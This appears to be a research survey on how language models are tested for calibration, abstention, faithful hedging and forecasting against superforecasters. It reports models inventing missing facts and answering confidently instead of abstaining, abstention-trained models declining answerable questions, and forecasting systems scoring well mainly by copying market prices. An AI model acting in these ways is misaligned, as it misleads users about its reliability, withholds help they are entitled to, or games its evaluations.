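The rise from 4.8 to 67 is a real improvement, since Artificial Analysis made version 1.1 harder by removing questions that most models could answer. But the rise seems to come entirely from more correct answers. When Fable 5.2 doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining at least as often as Claude 4.1 Opus did on the original questions.

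### Why the two measures rank models differently

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but Fable 5.2 ranks first on the main score. The two measures differ because the hallucination rate ignores every question the model got right, so a model that knows very little can do well on it by declining nearly everything. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that always declined would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a main score of 0, which would have put it fourth at launch.

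The hallucination rate can also penalize sensible decisions. Suppose a calibrated model is 87% sure of each of 100 answers and gives them all. It gets 87 right and 13 wrong, for a main score of 74. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering was the correct choice every time. But the model's hallucination rate is 100%, because it declined none of the 13 questions it got wrong, even though it had no way to tell which 13 those would be.

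A user deciding how far to trust the answers a model gives needs to know what share of them are wrong. Neither the main score nor the hallucination rate measures this directly. For Fable 5.2, the share is about 12/91, or 13%, ignoring partially correct answers.

### Questions that have no answer

Some questions have no right answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that, in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, avoiding wrong answers and avoiding unanswerable questions require different signals. Low confidence in an answer is a reason to decline, but a model can have high confidence in its answer to a question that rests on a false assumption.

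The main test of this ability is AbstentionBench. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 in total, and mixed in answerable ones to catch models that decline too much. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
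- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background leaves out a necessary fact. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, without giving the dog's weight.
- It's unclear what the user means.

Abstention here includes asking for a missing fact or pointing out a false assumption. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply counted as abstention, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

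None of the 20 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, did well on every set of questions. Recall was close to perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing information. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed the average. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many more needless refusals.

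### Does reasoning make models worse at abstaining?

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on maths problems with missing information, a subject their training had focused on. When one of them, s1.1, was given longer to reason, it became more accurate on answerable problems but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer.

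Both reasoning models had learned mainly by imitating written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Separate evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The model got worse at abstaining after the stage that used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in six families of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was wider in the reasoning versions, though part of that gap could reflect better answering. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 people tested. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter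 of their reasoning, then kept going. Training with a reward for stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. The problem therefore looks more like a tendency that training can change than an inability to detect missing information.

Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a cleaner test. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) did this with 13 models, using 300 questions about features added to the game Minecraft after March 2025. One question is how much protection copper horse armour gives. When the models had no access to documents, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them and raised it in none.

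Many of the lost abstentions became denials that copper horse armour exists. Thakur and colleagues count these as failures, because the model can't know what has been added since its training. That's reasonable, but the prompt didn't warn models that the game might have newer items. The finding about reasoning changes if denials count as abstentions. The claim that reasoning harms abstention is therefore well supported for the open models of 2025, but less certain as a general rule.

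### Recent models and missing options

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each question had an option to abstain and appeared in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. A model that recognises when the right answer is missing should abstain much more often on the second version.

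| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points across all eight models. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

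Wilcox and colleagues use the term "false abstention" for declining to answer when the right answer is present. The term is too harsh, since a model that can't identify the right answer should decline. Their results imply that when the right answer was present, Astra was right about 92% of the time it answered, compared with about 52% for Terra, which always answered. Astra answered selectively, and under a three-point penalty it would have scored far better than Terra.

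Astra's behaviour when the right answer was missing is harder to excuse. It answered 37% of the questions when the right answer was present, nearly always correctly, and still answered 26% after Wilcox and colleagues had removed it. On many questions it must have been able to identify the right answer, yet it picked a wrong one when the right one was missing. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found a similar weakness in models given "none of the above" as an option. However, language models wrote and checked the Arctic questions without expert review, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

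### Search agents that must judge their evidence

A model with a search tool has to decide whether the documents it has found are enough to answer the question. DeclineCraft tests this by mixing the 300 questions about newer features with 700 that the Minecraft documentation can answer. The models can search only documentation from before the features were added. Thakur and colleagues ran 27 models, some both with and without reasoning, for 40 combinations in all:

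| Setting | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Model judges the passages and can search twice more | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search helped a great deal with both tasks. Letting models judge their evidence and search again then reduced correct abstention by ten points and barely improved accuracy. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations and rose significantly in none. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

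The experiment can't show whether the extra searches or the extra text caused the harm. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the text's content matters a lot. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the evidence they found was positive, meaning it seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% when it was all negative. More searching gives a model more chances to find something that looks relevant.

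Training can make search agents more careful. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, examined agents built on a model with 7 billion parameters. The original model answered without finding clear and sufficient evidence in 63.1% of runs, compared with 35.3% for versions trained with reinforcement learning to search. However, the trained versions also withheld an answer more often when they had good evidence, in 8.5% of runs compared with 3.0% for the original model.

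The same trade-off is much larger in models trained specifically to abstain. In DeclineCraft, one such model, Trust-Align 3B, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions after a single search, up from 35.7% for the model it was built on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that could be answered from the documentation.

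## Does a model's wording match its confidence?

A model's wording usually matches its confidence only weakly. The models in the main studies stated most answers as plain facts unless they were told to express doubt, and even then their hedges often didn't match their confidence. This matters because most users see only the wording, not a confidence percentage.

### Two tests of the same words

One test compares how confident a model's wording sounds with how often the model is right, like the calibration tests in earlier sections. The other compares the wording with the model's own confidence, and researchers use the term "faithfulness" for a match between the two.

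A reply can be faithful to the model's confidence and still fail the accuracy test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about common misconceptions. It gives the same answer every time a tester repeats a question, always sounds certain, and gets half the questions right. If it replies "Bats are definitely blind," the wording is faithful because the model is as confident as it sounds, but it fails the accuracy test because replies with this wording are right only half the time. "Bats may be blind" would pass the accuracy test because it fits the 50% success rate, but it would understate the model's confidence.

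*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that faithfulness is a more achievable goal than accuracy, because it requires a model's words to match its internal state rather than the world. A faithful model would still make confident errors like the one about bats, which only more knowledge would remove.

They also prefer hedging to declining to answer. In their simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it would have to give up 52% of its right answers. A model that hedges can keep them all. But the user must then decide which hedged answers to rely on, and the hedges help with that only to the extent that the model's confidence predicts which answers are right.

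### How testers measure faithfulness

Later studies build on a method from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*:

1. The model answers a question, and a second language model, the judge, picks out each claim in the reply.
2. The tester asks the question 20 more times. The model's confidence in a claim is the share of these replies that don't contradict it.
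3. The judge rates how decisive the wording is, meaning the probability that a reader would give the claim on the basis of the wording alone.
4. The tester compares the two figures.

For a reply with n claims, where dᵢ is the decisiveness of claim i and cᵢ is the model's confidence in it:

Faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dᵢ − cᵢ|

Suppose a reply states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". The judge rates the first claim 100% decisive and the second 50%. None of the 20 extra replies contradicts the first claim and two contradict the second, so the model's confidence is 100% in the first and 90% in the second. The reply hedges too much on the birth year, where decisiveness and confidence differ by 0.4. The gap for the first claim is 0, so the average gap is 0.2 and the faithfulness is 1 minus that, or 0.8.

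A simple average over replies would favour models that are nearly always confident, since unhedged statements would suit almost all their answers. Yona and colleagues therefore sort replies into ten groups by confidence and give each group equal weight. The resulting score, cMFG, is 1 when wording matches confidence perfectly and 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain.

Yona, Geva and Matias treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence, but this is too low. A model that worded every answer as a 50-50 guess would have an average gap of 0.25 over the ten groups, and so would score 0.75. That is higher than the 0.5 to 0.7 they report as typical for leading models. A model may score higher just by hedging more, whether or not it hedges the right answers, so testers also need to check whether its decisiveness rises and falls with its confidence.

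A single decisiveness rating also hides differences between readers, who don't all take "probably" to mean the same thing. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) addresses this by treating the confidence a phrase conveys as a distribution.

### Hedging on request

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini and two GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on how well their wording matched their confidence. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score from 0.54 to 0.70 on PopQA, a set with many questions about obscure subjects. With worked examples added to the instruction, the model scored only 0.53. Even in two of the best cases, the decisiveness of a model's answers was only weakly correlated with its confidence.

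In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten question sets. They first checked the judge on 300 answers containing hedges whose strength people had already rated. The 2024 judging method correlated with the human ratings at 0.210, compared with 0.665 for their own. The 2024 method's low correlation casts doubt on small differences between the 2024 scores, but not on the finding that models didn't hedge unless told to.

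Without instructions, the 16 models had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best prompt for each question set, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Some of the lowest scores are poor measures of wording. Two models scored 0.00 on one question set, which can happen only when some of the ten confidence groups contain no replies. If all ten contain replies, even the worst possible wording scores 0.25.

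Liu, Yona and colleagues then wrote "metacognitive" prompts, which describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging phrases. These prompts raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction. Human evaluators preferred the resulting replies to those from a simple instruction to express uncertainty 83% of the time.

It is less clear whether the prompts led models to hedge the right answers. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple instruction and 0.75 with the metacognitive prompts, but it would also have scored 0.75 by wording every answer as a 50-50 guess. With prompts that included hedging phrases but didn't mention self-awareness, it scored 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the gain came from the phrases.

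### Do a model's hedges have a stable meaning?

A model might say "perhaps" when it is 90% confident. This would do little harm if it always used the word that way, because users could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are this consistent, using 13 models and 11 question sets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence, again estimated from repeated answers, over the sentences containing that hedge. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

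The table shows five of the models. The error is the average distance between a hedge's usual confidence and the model's confidence in a new sentence with the same hedge. Rank agreement is the correlation between the order of the hedges on one question set and their order on another.

| Model | Error, same question set | Error, different set | Rank agreement | Rank agreement without unhedged sentences |
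|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

All 13 models had larger errors on a different question set. The same hedge, such as "probably", also tended to go with higher confidence on sets where the model was more accurate. For most models, much of the apparent stability in the order of the hedges came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, so a user can learn something from whether a model hedges but much less from which hedge it uses.

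Larger models generally had more stable hedges, partly because their different hedges went with more similar levels of confidence. If every hedge meant 90%, the hedges would be perfectly stable, but readers would learn nothing from which one a model chose. A metacognitive prompt also made confidence more similar across hedges in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried it on. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of confidence across hedges fell from 29% of the average to 13%. This fits the suspicion that such prompts mostly make models hedge more without improving where they hedge.

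### Reasoning models

A reasoning model rarely goes through the same steps in two attempts at a hard problem, so testers can't easily compare its full replies. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the reasoning up to a given step and had the model continue from there ten times. They took the share of continuations that agreed with the step as the model's confidence in it. They also estimated confidence from token probabilities and from the model's internal states. The study covered seven models and five sets of problems in mathematics, science, law and other subjects.

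The result depends heavily on how testers define confidence. Over whole stretches of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-based estimate but at only 0.10 with the estimate from repeated continuations. Decisive wording also did not indicate a right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.68 for decisiveness but answered only 6.3% of questions correctly.

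Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions trained on written reasoning. These are the results on graduate-level questions, using token-based confidence and a modified faithfulness score:

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
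| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The reasoning versions used far more phrases that express hesitation or self-correction, but their confidence changed much less. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution reflect their confidence.

That conclusion may be too harsh. The modified score covers only the range of confidence that a model uses, so the ordinary Qwen model could score well by being confident and sounding certain nearly all the time. "Wait, let me check" may also be a useful step in solving a problem rather than a message to the user, who may read only the final answer. The study does show that the metacognitive prompts don't carry over to reasoning models, whose faithfulness they left almost unchanged.

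### What readers infer from an explanation

These studies use a judge model in place of a human reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested 301 human readers. They saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured the models' own confidence from token probabilities, including P(True) for short answers.

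With ordinary explanations, the readers' estimates were much worse calibrated than the models' confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers trusted the answers too much. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models. The models' confidence therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong that readers didn't get from the explanations.

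In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the wording and the length of the explanations. Readers' estimates were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". Readers also trusted long explanations most, short ones less, and a bare statement of confidence least. Yet the extra text didn't help them spot errors, since their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. A test that measured only the effect of hedges would not detect this effect of length.

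The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. Both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed. This is promising, but it is a simulation based on existing ratings, and readers who always saw well-matched wording might respond differently.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most readers lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, so knowing which answers to doubt may have been of limited use because they couldn't check them.

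### Long answers

A biography may contain 20 claims, 18 of them right. One confidence figure and one verdict for the whole text would not show which two are wrong, so testers score each claim separately. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) requires a claim to state a single fact, to be checkable against evidence, and to make sense without the rest of the reply. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, and the tester marks it right or wrong against an outside source. With a confidence and a verdict for each claim, testers can use the same scores as for short answers.

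Some tests use larger units, such as the whole sentences scored in *LoVeC* (2025). A sentence can be partly right, so its factual score can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Answer agreement is harder to measure here because a repeated reply may omit a claim. Suppose a model writes a biography saying that a physicist played the violin. It then writes 20 more, of which six agree, two deny it and 12 don't mention music. Liu and Cohan count only contradictions, which would put the model's confidence at 90%. *DECK* (2026) proposes counting only the replies that contain or imply the claim, which would put it at 30%. The first rule makes obscure details look too certain, while the second makes true but minor details look doubtful. *DECK* also lists as unsolved the problem of matching claims between differently worded replies.

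Testers can instead combine the token probabilities into one score for each claim. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) then adjusts these scores so that they can be read as probabilities.

Claims in the same reply also tend to be right or wrong together. If a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography will be wrong. A thousand claims from 50 biographies are therefore weaker evidence about calibration than answers to a thousand separate questions, and testers should base their margins of error on the number of biographies.

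## How are models tested on forecasts of future events?

Testers ask a model for the probability of an event that hasn't happened yet, wait for the outcome, and score the forecast. In 2026, the best AI forecasting systems became about as accurate as top human forecasters on standard questions. There is less evidence that they are more accurate than those forecasters, or that their forecasts add much information beyond the odds on prediction markets.

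### Why forecasting is a demanding test

A model can't have memorised the result of an election that hasn't taken place, as it might have memorised the answer to a trivia question. The best forecast is also usually well away from 0% and 100%, so the model has to distinguish a 20% chance from a 40% one. On a quiz where it knows most of the answers, it can look well calibrated by stating 95% every time.

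Brier scores are also easier to compare here than in question-answering tests, because everyone who forecasts the same events is scored against the same outcomes. Apart from luck, a lower score means better probabilities.

### From question to score

A forecasting test usually has four steps:

1. Testers collect yes-or-no questions, each with a deadline and exact rules for deciding the outcome.
2. They decide what information the model gets, such as recent news, a market price or a search tool.
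3. The model gives the probability that the answer is yes.
4. Once the question resolves, meaning that its outcome is known, the testers score the forecast.

Testers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about past events that happened after the model's training data ends, which is known as a backtest. Danny Halawi and colleagues did this in 2024 with questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. In their system, a language model wrote search queries for a news service, then filtered and summarised the articles before making a forecast. Without this help, GPT-4 was much less accurate than the combined forecasts of human crowds. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), who report these details in *ForecastBench*, point out that the training data of newer models soon extended past January 2024, so the questions could not be used to test those models.

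### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), avoids this problem by using only questions whose answers are not yet known. Half the questions come from the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket and from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a crowd forecast. Software generates the other half by filling in templates with data from Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance, the conflict database ACLED and two economic databases. One such question was whether riots in the Philippines would rise above their recent average.

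The software adds new questions every night and removes resolved ones. Every two weeks it draws a new set of 500 questions, down from 1,000 originally. Models have to forecast all of them, and a missing forecast on a data question counts as a forecast of 50%.

For the human comparison in July 2024, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Each person received 20 questions from a shared set of 200. The superforecasters had nine days and could discuss their forecasts in the second half. The median superforecaster forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was given the market prices, and the best model score without them was 0.136.

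Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 after adjusting for question difficulty, where lower scores are better. The public had fallen from second place to 22nd in the rankings. Extending the trend in a straight line, they expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

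In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether the superforecasters were more accurate gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These p-values are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The superforecasters still ranked first overall in early July, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

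Cassi had also moved ahead of the superforecasters on market questions, a first for any AI system. By 11 August its score on them was 76.6, against 75.6 for the superforecasters, as reported by a pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*. These scores use the Brier Index, which the leaderboard adopted in March 2026:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Cassi's one-point lead equals about 0.005 in Brier score. FRI first described the index as strictly proper, then withdrew that claim in an addendum to *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. On a single question, the index measures absolute error, which rewards exaggerated confidence. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

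### Fresh human forecasters at Metaculus

Metaculus runs tournaments in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions, so the human forecasts are never out of date. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on other questions. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

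| Season | Bot team's score | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest difference has a p-value of 0.935. For the spring season, Metaculus gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

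These results apply to specialised systems, which may combine several models with extensive searches. Metaculus also runs simple bots that each use one model, a standard prompt and a news summary. In spring 2026, only one of these simple bots reached the top 20.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. In August 2026, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, another tournament. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. The ForecastBench and Metaculus results support "equal" much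 better than "beat", since neither shows a statistically significant AI lead over the human team.

### KalshiBench

A test from December 2025 produced a much worse result, but the scoring probably misread many of the forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which uses questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. Five models forecast 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after their stated training cutoffs. The models saw only each question and its resolution rules.

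Nel's skill score compares each model with a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the share of questions that resolve yes. The base rate was 40%, so this forecaster has a Brier score of about 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6). A model with a negative skill score did worse than that.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Reported ECE | Reported skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 | 0.057 |
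| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 | −0.407 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 | −0.446 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 | −0.437 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 | −0.799 |

Nel concludes that only Claude beat the base rate and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. Both conclusions depend on how the models reported their confidence. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that answered "no" and put the chance of yes at 10% should have written 10. But GPT-5.2 answered "yes" only 69 times and gave a number of 50 or more 299 times. It was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Claude seems to have mostly followed the instruction, since it answered "yes" 109 times and gave a number of 50 or more 123 times.

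The average confidence column avoids this problem because it uses the stated number or 100 minus that number, whichever is larger. It shows that all five models were overconfident, by 4.5 to 16 percentage points. A rough recalculation from the paper's averages gives GPT-5.2 a Brier score of about 0.25 instead of the reported 0.433, and puts all five models between 0.22 and 0.26, close to the base-rate forecaster's 0.24. Claude's ECE also looks better given that a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same spread of forecasts would get roughly 0.06 by chance.

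The finding about reasoning is weaker still, because Nel compared models from different companies and did not test the same model with and without reasoning. Overall, KalshiBench is reasonable evidence that the models of late 2025 were overconfident when they forecast without current information, but it is not reasonable evidence that most of them did much worse than base rates.

Results from ForecastBench are consistent with this correction. Dominus reports that FRI's test models had a median index of 51.5 on market questions when they weren't given the market price, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. The systems that match superforecasters have much more information. However, their results are mainly reported as Brier scores, which don't directly show whether the overconfidence is gone.

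### Leaks from the future

Backtests are fair only if the model can't know what happened. Karger and colleagues warn that developers' stated training cutoffs are often estimates and that post-training can add knowledge from after the cutoff. Search can also reveal the outcome, because a web page with an early date may contain text added after the event.

*AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111 (lower is better). The system's developers found that 1.65% of search results leaked information from after the forecast date. Even a few leaks could explain the system's 0.003 lead, because one leaked answer can turn a 60% forecast into a 99% one. The developers also ran a live test against market prices, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

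Even without leaks, a newer model may have an advantage in a backtest. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that a model with more recent training data knows more about the situation just before the event, so it can search more effectively. The best remedy is to collect forecasts before the event happens, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do. If that takes too long, testers can restrict searches to saved copies of pages and compare models with similar training cutoffs.

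### Copying the market

A model can get a good score on market questions by repeating the market price. The prompts for ForecastBench's main leaderboard include the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and that 26 of the 122 matched exactly. Copying the price is a sensible way to get an accurate forecast, but the resulting score is almost no evidence of the model's own judgment.

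Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the price in the prompt unchanged would have a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher. FRI's own test models had a median of 68.1 when given the price, slightly worse than submitting it unchanged.

Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, a harder standard because that price reflects ten more days of news. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to being significantly better, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 below the market's. Each lead is significant if tested alone, and testing them alone is defensible because other people had singled out these two forecasters before the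 analysis.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that copying market prices could explain the AI systems' success on market questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market and cited market prices as a main source in its explanations. But copying alone can't explain Cassi's result, because Cassi scored almost six points higher than copying market prices would have. The superforecasters also had the market prices, and some referred to them in their explanations.

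Testers can leave prices out of the prompt, as FRI does for a separate leaderboard, but a system with web access can look them up. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but this only stops the bots from copying those forecasts. Dominus proposes the most useful remedy, which is to publish the score for copying next to every other score.

### Related outcomes and small differences

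A thousand forecasts may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones would. ForecastBench includes up to eight forecasts on the same data question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. If a share price jumps next week and stays high, most of those forecasts will be right or wrong together. Different questions can also be related, since one recession would affect many stocks and economic figures. If 400 forecasts came in groups of four, with identical outcomes within each group, they would provide only as much evidence as 100 independent forecasts. The true margin of error would then be twice as wide as one calculated by treating all 400 as independent.

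One remedy is to limit near-duplicates, as Nel did by allowing at most two questions from each series on Kalshi. Testers can also calculate margins of error by resampling whole groups of related questions. Karger and colleagues tested the relationships directly by asking models for the probability of each combination of two events. GPT-4o scored 0.130 on the set that included these combinations. The superforecasters would have scored better, at 0.076, even if their separate forecasts were combined as though the events were unrelated.

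Differences in Brier score between good forecasters are also small compared with the variation due to luck. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 80%. The second forecaster's expected score is only 0.01 worse, but on any single question their actual score is 0.05 better if the event happens and 0.15 worse if it doesn't. It would take about 340 independent questions like this for the expected difference to be twice its standard error, or about 1,300 if the second forecaster said 75%.

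Cassi's and the superforecasters' scores on market questions differ by about 0.005, and the superforecasters' score is based on 57 resolved questions, so their order could easily be due to luck. Luck has more effect on the top ranks when many systems enter, because some of the top scorers in a large group will have been lucky. Metaculus reduces this problem by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and comparing it with the professionals on another.

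### Slow answers and an old human baseline

Some ForecastBench questions won't resolve for years. In the original design, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast. This gives an early result, but it penalises forecasters who disagree with the crowd, even when they are right. FRI waits 50 days before adding a model to the main leaderboard. A preliminary leaderboard appears sooner, but it covers only data questions, where models can benefit from processing large amounts of data quickly.

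The slow pace makes it especially hard to compare AI systems with human forecasters. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems of 2026 answered different questions. To compare them on market questions, FRI subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017. FRI then adds the market's average score over all the questions so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score.

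This method assumes that a lead over the market means the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market on questions that are harder for the market, but that correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' score. The final step also makes the index depend on how hard the average question is. The superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average question had become harder, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable.

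Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, although the 2024 study included a group stage. Its stronger objection is that a single forecast made two years earlier is a poor measure of what superforecasters can do now. FRI acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

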